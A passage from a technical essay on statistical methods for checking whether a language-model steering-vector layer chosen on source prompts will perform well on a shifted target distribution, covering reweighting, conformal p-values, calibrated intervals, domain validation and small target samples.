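Reweighting also depends on two assumptions, which Ulichney and Coston (2026) state for a similar problem in *Beyond the Training Distribution*. They estimate how well a fixed medical prediction model will do in a new hospital, using patients with known outcomes from the old hospital and patients without outcomes from the new one. First, patients with the same recorded features must have the same distribution of outcomes in both hospitals. A shift that meets this condition is called covariate shift. The second assumption, called overlap, is that the ratio of target to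 source frequencies has an upper limit, so every kind of patient in the new hospital must be reasonably common in the old one.

Ulichney and Coston point out that the first assumption can't be tested directly with the available data. When they violated it in simulations, every estimator they tried became more biased as the violation grew. Their own estimator combines the weights with a prediction of each patient's expected error, which makes it less sensitive to mistakes in either one. It doesn't protect against a change in the outcomes.

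For a language model, the two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. If x is the full text of a prompt, the first assumption holds almost automatically, since steering the same model on the same text has the same effect whichever distribution the text came from. But hardly any target prompts appear word for word in the source, so there is almost no overlap. If x is a rough description, such as length or topic, there may be plenty of overlap, but long source prompts may differ from long target prompts in ways that affect steering. Neither choice of x works for a move from multiple-choice questions to conversations, because reweighting the questions cannot produce conversations.

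### Choosing prompts instead of layers

Weights can also help a researcher decide which target prompts to steer. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) presents a method for selecting cases whose unseen outcomes are probably large, such as untested molecules that may bind to a protein. For steering, each case would be a target prompt, and its outcome would be how much the frozen intervention improves the answer.

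The method needs a model that predicts the outcome, and a set of calibration cases that the prediction model hasn't seen and whose outcomes are known. Suppose it predicts an improvement of 0.9 for a new prompt, and the researcher wants to steer only if the improvement exceeds 0.5. The prediction would have to be too high by at least 0.4 for steering to be a mistake. The p-value measures how often that happens on the calibration prompts, weighted to resemble the target:

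p = (weight of calibration prompts with overestimates above 0.4 + weight of the new prompt) / (weight of all calibration prompts + weight of the new prompt).

With 99 calibration prompts, three such overestimates and equal weights, p is 4/100, or 0.04. With the weights from the previous example and 79 short and 20 long calibration prompts, p rises to 16/103.75, or 0.15, if the new prompt and the three prompts with overestimates are all long. Selecting a prompt whenever p is at most 0.05 keeps the chance of selecting it wrongly to at most 5%, even if the prediction model is poor, although a poor model means that fewer prompts are selected.

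With many target prompts, the researcher will usually want to control the false discovery rate instead. All the p-values share the same calibration data, and Jin and Candès showed that weighting can destroy the kind of dependence that would justify the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They therefore compute a separate threshold for each case and drop some of the selected cases, which guarantees that the false discovery rate stays at or below the target for any sample size. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also kept to the target in all of their experiments.

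Errors in the weights weaken the guarantee. If the estimated weights can be wrong by a factor of γ in either direction, the limit on the false discovery rate rises by a factor of up to γ². With a 10% target and weights that are wrong by a factor of up to two, the guaranteed limit rises to about 40%. Jin and Candès knew the correct weights in their main drug-discovery test, on 41,127 molecules, because they created the shift themselves, but a researcher with prompts from real users would have to estimate them.

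This method can't choose among layers. Its guarantee assumes that the cases are random draws from a population, which the 32 layers of a model are not. After someone has chosen layer 14, a researcher could use the method to identify the target prompts on which that layer is likely to work.

### Treating the shift as random

When a researcher can't describe the shift, a wider interval may be the best available answer. In *Calibrated inference* (2023), Jeong and Rothenhäusler treat the source as a randomly distorted copy of the target. Some kinds of prompt are slightly too common in the source and others slightly too rare, with no pattern. For a candidate named in advance, the variance of its observed score around its true score on the target is then roughly

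σ² × (1/n + v),

where σ² is the variance of single-prompt scores and v is the strength of the distortion. More prompts shrink the first term but not the second.

In the invented example, σ² is 0.21 and the peculiar part has a variance of 0.0016, so v is about 0.0076. For one layer, the textbook interval extends 0.059 each way and the calibrated interval extends 0.098. With unlimited prompts, the textbook interval would shrink to zero, but the calibrated one would still extend 0.078 each way. The calibrated interval covers only an undistorted target. If the target has its own random peculiarities, as in the three-part model, their variance has to be added too, which widens the interval from 0.098 to 0.125 each way.

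The textbook calculation can't detect v, because it measures only how much scores vary within the source. Jeong and Rothenhäusler instead estimate the ratio of the full variance to the textbook variance, which they call δ². Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, describe two ways to do so:

- Compute several different estimates of the same quantity and compare their disagreement with what sampling noise alone would produce. If the squared differences are four times as large as expected, δ² is about 4 and the interval should be twice as wide.
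- Use facts already known about the target, such as the average length of its prompts. For each fact, divide the gap between the source average and the known value by its standard error and square the result. The average of these squares estimates δ².

The second way, which uses known facts, suits steering better. The first requires estimates that would agree if there were unlimited data and no shift. A researcher could compare the steering effect in several groups of prompts, but vectors often help some prompts and harm others, so the groups would disagree even without a shift. That would usually make δ too large and the interval wider than necessary. The second way has the drawback that a single known fact gives a poor estimate of δ. Even with ten unrelated facts, the estimate of δ² has a typical error of about 45%.

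Both ways rely on the strong symmetry assumption that the distortion affects every quantity in proportion to its ordinary variance. Without it, a discrepancy in prompt length could not be used to estimate a discrepancy in steering accuracy. Jeong and Rothenhäusler argue that this assumption is still weaker than the usual one of no shift. In their simulations, the calibrated intervals had much better coverage than ordinary ones, especially with many examples and a strong shift, but the simulated shifts were random in the way the method assumes. A deliberate change, such as an attacker's search for wordings that defeat a steering vector, is not random.

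For such cases, Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann also describe a worst-case interval. The researcher sets a limit d on how far the target may lie from the source, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, the interval must extend a further √(2d) on each side. A limit of only 0.02 adds 0.2 standard deviations on each side, however large the sample. The researcher cannot determine d from the source data.

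None of these intervals corrects for choosing the layer with the highest measured accuracy. A researcher could also correct for that by using the larger standard error in a Bonferroni interval for all 32 layers. In the invented example, the combined standard error is 0.064, so the interval around 0.82 extends 0.20 each way, from 0.62 to beyond 1. It contains the true target accuracy of 0.73, but it excludes only accuracies below 0.62.

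### Leaving out whole domains

A researcher with data from several distributions, or domains, can see how much scores change between them. In leave-one-domain-out validation, the researcher fits the steering vectors on all domains but one, scores every layer on the domain left out, and repeats this for each domain. The researcher then chooses the layer with the best average score.

The three-part model suggests that drawing prompts from several domains should help. If the 230 prompts in the example came from four domains with independent peculiarities, the variance of the peculiar part would fall from 0.0016 to 0.0004. The winner would then average 0.740 on a new domain, slightly more than with unlimited prompts from a single domain.

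The number of domains tested limits the precision of even an honest estimate for a new domain, just as the number of templates does. Suppose a frozen layer's scores on five fresh domains have a standard deviation of 0.05. The 95% interval is then ±0.06 for the average over all such domains and ±0.15 for the score on a sixth. Both intervals assume that the sixth domain resembles the first five as much as they resemble one another. If the sixth domain is conversation, results from five multiple-choice datasets can't establish that.

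A staged study from November 2026 tested whether validation of this kind leads to better choices. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, chose settings for image classifiers, such as the learning rate, with 64 candidate settings for each task. The standard rule picked the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out images from all source domains pooled together. Zaveri developed an alternative on eight tasks from two benchmarks, using the results on their target domains:

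1. Keep the 16 settings with the highest pooled accuracy.
2. Score each of them on every source domain in turn, after training on the others.
3. Choose the setting with the highest average minus standard deviation across those domains.

Zaveri then fixed the rule and tested it on 14 target domains from two other benchmarks. Its average advantage over pooled validation was 0.097 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960. It did better on five targets and worse on nine. In all 14 cases, the chosen setting scored better than the standard choice on robustness across source domains, as expected, because the rule selects for that score.

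An earlier experiment in the same study used a different rule, which combined the average result over the left-out domains with the worst one. On pictures in four styles, the rule's difference from pooled validation was −0.121 points, with an interval that included zero. On product reviews, the difference was −0.344 points, with an interval entirely below zero.

The interval includes a gain or a loss of most of a percentage point, and retraining the same setting with another random seed typically changed its target accuracy by one or two points. The result therefore doesn't show that the two kinds of validation are equally good. Zaveri suggests several possible explanations. The source domains may not differ from each other in the way that the target differs from them. Each trial model also learns from one fewer domain than the final model. A penalty for variation adds noise, since a standard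 deviation computed from three domains typically misses the true value by about half.

Pooled validation did fairly well, at least on the eight tasks where Zaveri measured all 64 settings on the target. Its choice was on average 0.94 points below the best setting, while the median setting was 2.8 to 9.5 points below the best, depending on the task. The peculiar part of the scores must have been smaller on these tasks than in the invented example. But these were training settings for image classifiers, and nobody knows whether layers and steering strengths carry over equally well.

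### Should researchers choose on the target?

Researchers who study generalisation to new domains have long disagreed about whether target data may influence the choice. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, defend using target data to choose, because validation on source data can select for features that fail in other domains. Their example is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two colours. In the two training domains, colour predicts the label correctly for 90% and 80% of the images, while digit shape does so for only 75%. In the test domain, colour predicts the label correctly for 10%.

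Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 86.4% on the training domains and 14.0% on the test domain, while the method of Dong and colleagues scored 70.2% and 70.6%. The ordinarily trained model would score higher on held-out images from the training domains, however many were used. In the three-part model, its peculiar part is large and changes sign on the target. Dong and colleagues add that labelling a few target examples is usually feasible, and that deploying a model without checking it on the target would be unrealistic.

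Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024), in *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*, agree that validating on source data gives a poor estimate of generalisation, but they call validation on the test distribution "a malpractice to avoid". They altered source images in 76 ways, such as changing their colours or adding noise, and validated on the altered images. Across seven combinations of dataset and network, models chosen this way reached over 98% of the accuracy of those chosen with the test set. Compared with ordinary source validation, the relative improvement was 15.4% for choosing between methods but only 1.6% for choosing a learning rate.

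An interpretability researcher could similarly reword the source prompts or change the system prompt before scoring the layers. This protects only against shifts that resemble these changes, and it doesn't estimate accuracy on the real target.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Dong and colleagues used test-domain data to choose their settings, so their 70.6% is a poor guide to what someone without target data would achieve. Choosing settings on the test domain undermines a claim that a method works on unseen domains. But if a researcher wants to steer a model for a known group of users, those users' prompts are the right data for choosing a layer, provided the researcher measures the result on other prompts from the same users.

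### A small labelled target sample

A random sample of target prompts with graded answers avoids most of these assumptions, including those about whether the shift is random, whether the distributions overlap, and how the researcher chose the layer. To estimate the accuracy of one frozen choice to within five percentage points, the researcher needs at most 385 independent target prompts, as for any held-out test, or 303 if the accuracy is about 0.73. A smaller sample reveals only large failures. With 50 prompts, the interval extends 12 points each way, so a fall from 0.79 to 0.73 could easily go unnoticed.

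Choosing again takes more data. The table shows how much is needed for a 95% interval of ±5 points around the final choice, assuming the worst-case variance.

| Plan | Target prompts | Steered runs |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm one frozen layer | 385 | 385 |
| Choose among 5 layers shortlisted on source data, with Bonferroni intervals | 664 | 3,320 |
| Choose among all 32 layers, with Bonferroni intervals | about 1,000 | about 32,000 |
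| Choose among all 32 layers on 200 prompts, then test the winner on 385 others | 585 | 6,785 |

The last plan is the cheapest way to reconsider all 32 layers. How good its choice is depends on how much the layers differ on the target. In the invented example, their true target accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.05, which combines general merit with the target's own peculiar part. Choosing on n target prompts gives an average accuracy of

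0.70 + 2.07 × 0.0025 / √(0.0025 + 0.21/n).

That is 0.763 with 50 target prompts and 0.787 with 200, compared with 0.732 for the layer chosen on the source. By this formula, choosing a layer with about nine target prompts works as well as choosing it with 230 source prompts, although the normal approximation is rough for so few prompts.

The advantage depends on how large the peculiar part is. If its standard deviation were 0.01 instead of 0.04 in both distributions, the researcher would need about 156 target prompts to match the source choice, and a small target sample would be better used to confirm that choice. A researcher who doesn't know which case applies can test the frozen layer first. Only if it does badly would they need to run a new sweep and test the best layer on fresh target prompts.

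The sample also has to come from the population that will use the intervention. Prompts that a researcher writes to imitate users come from a different distribution, and so do last year's prompts if people now use the model differently.
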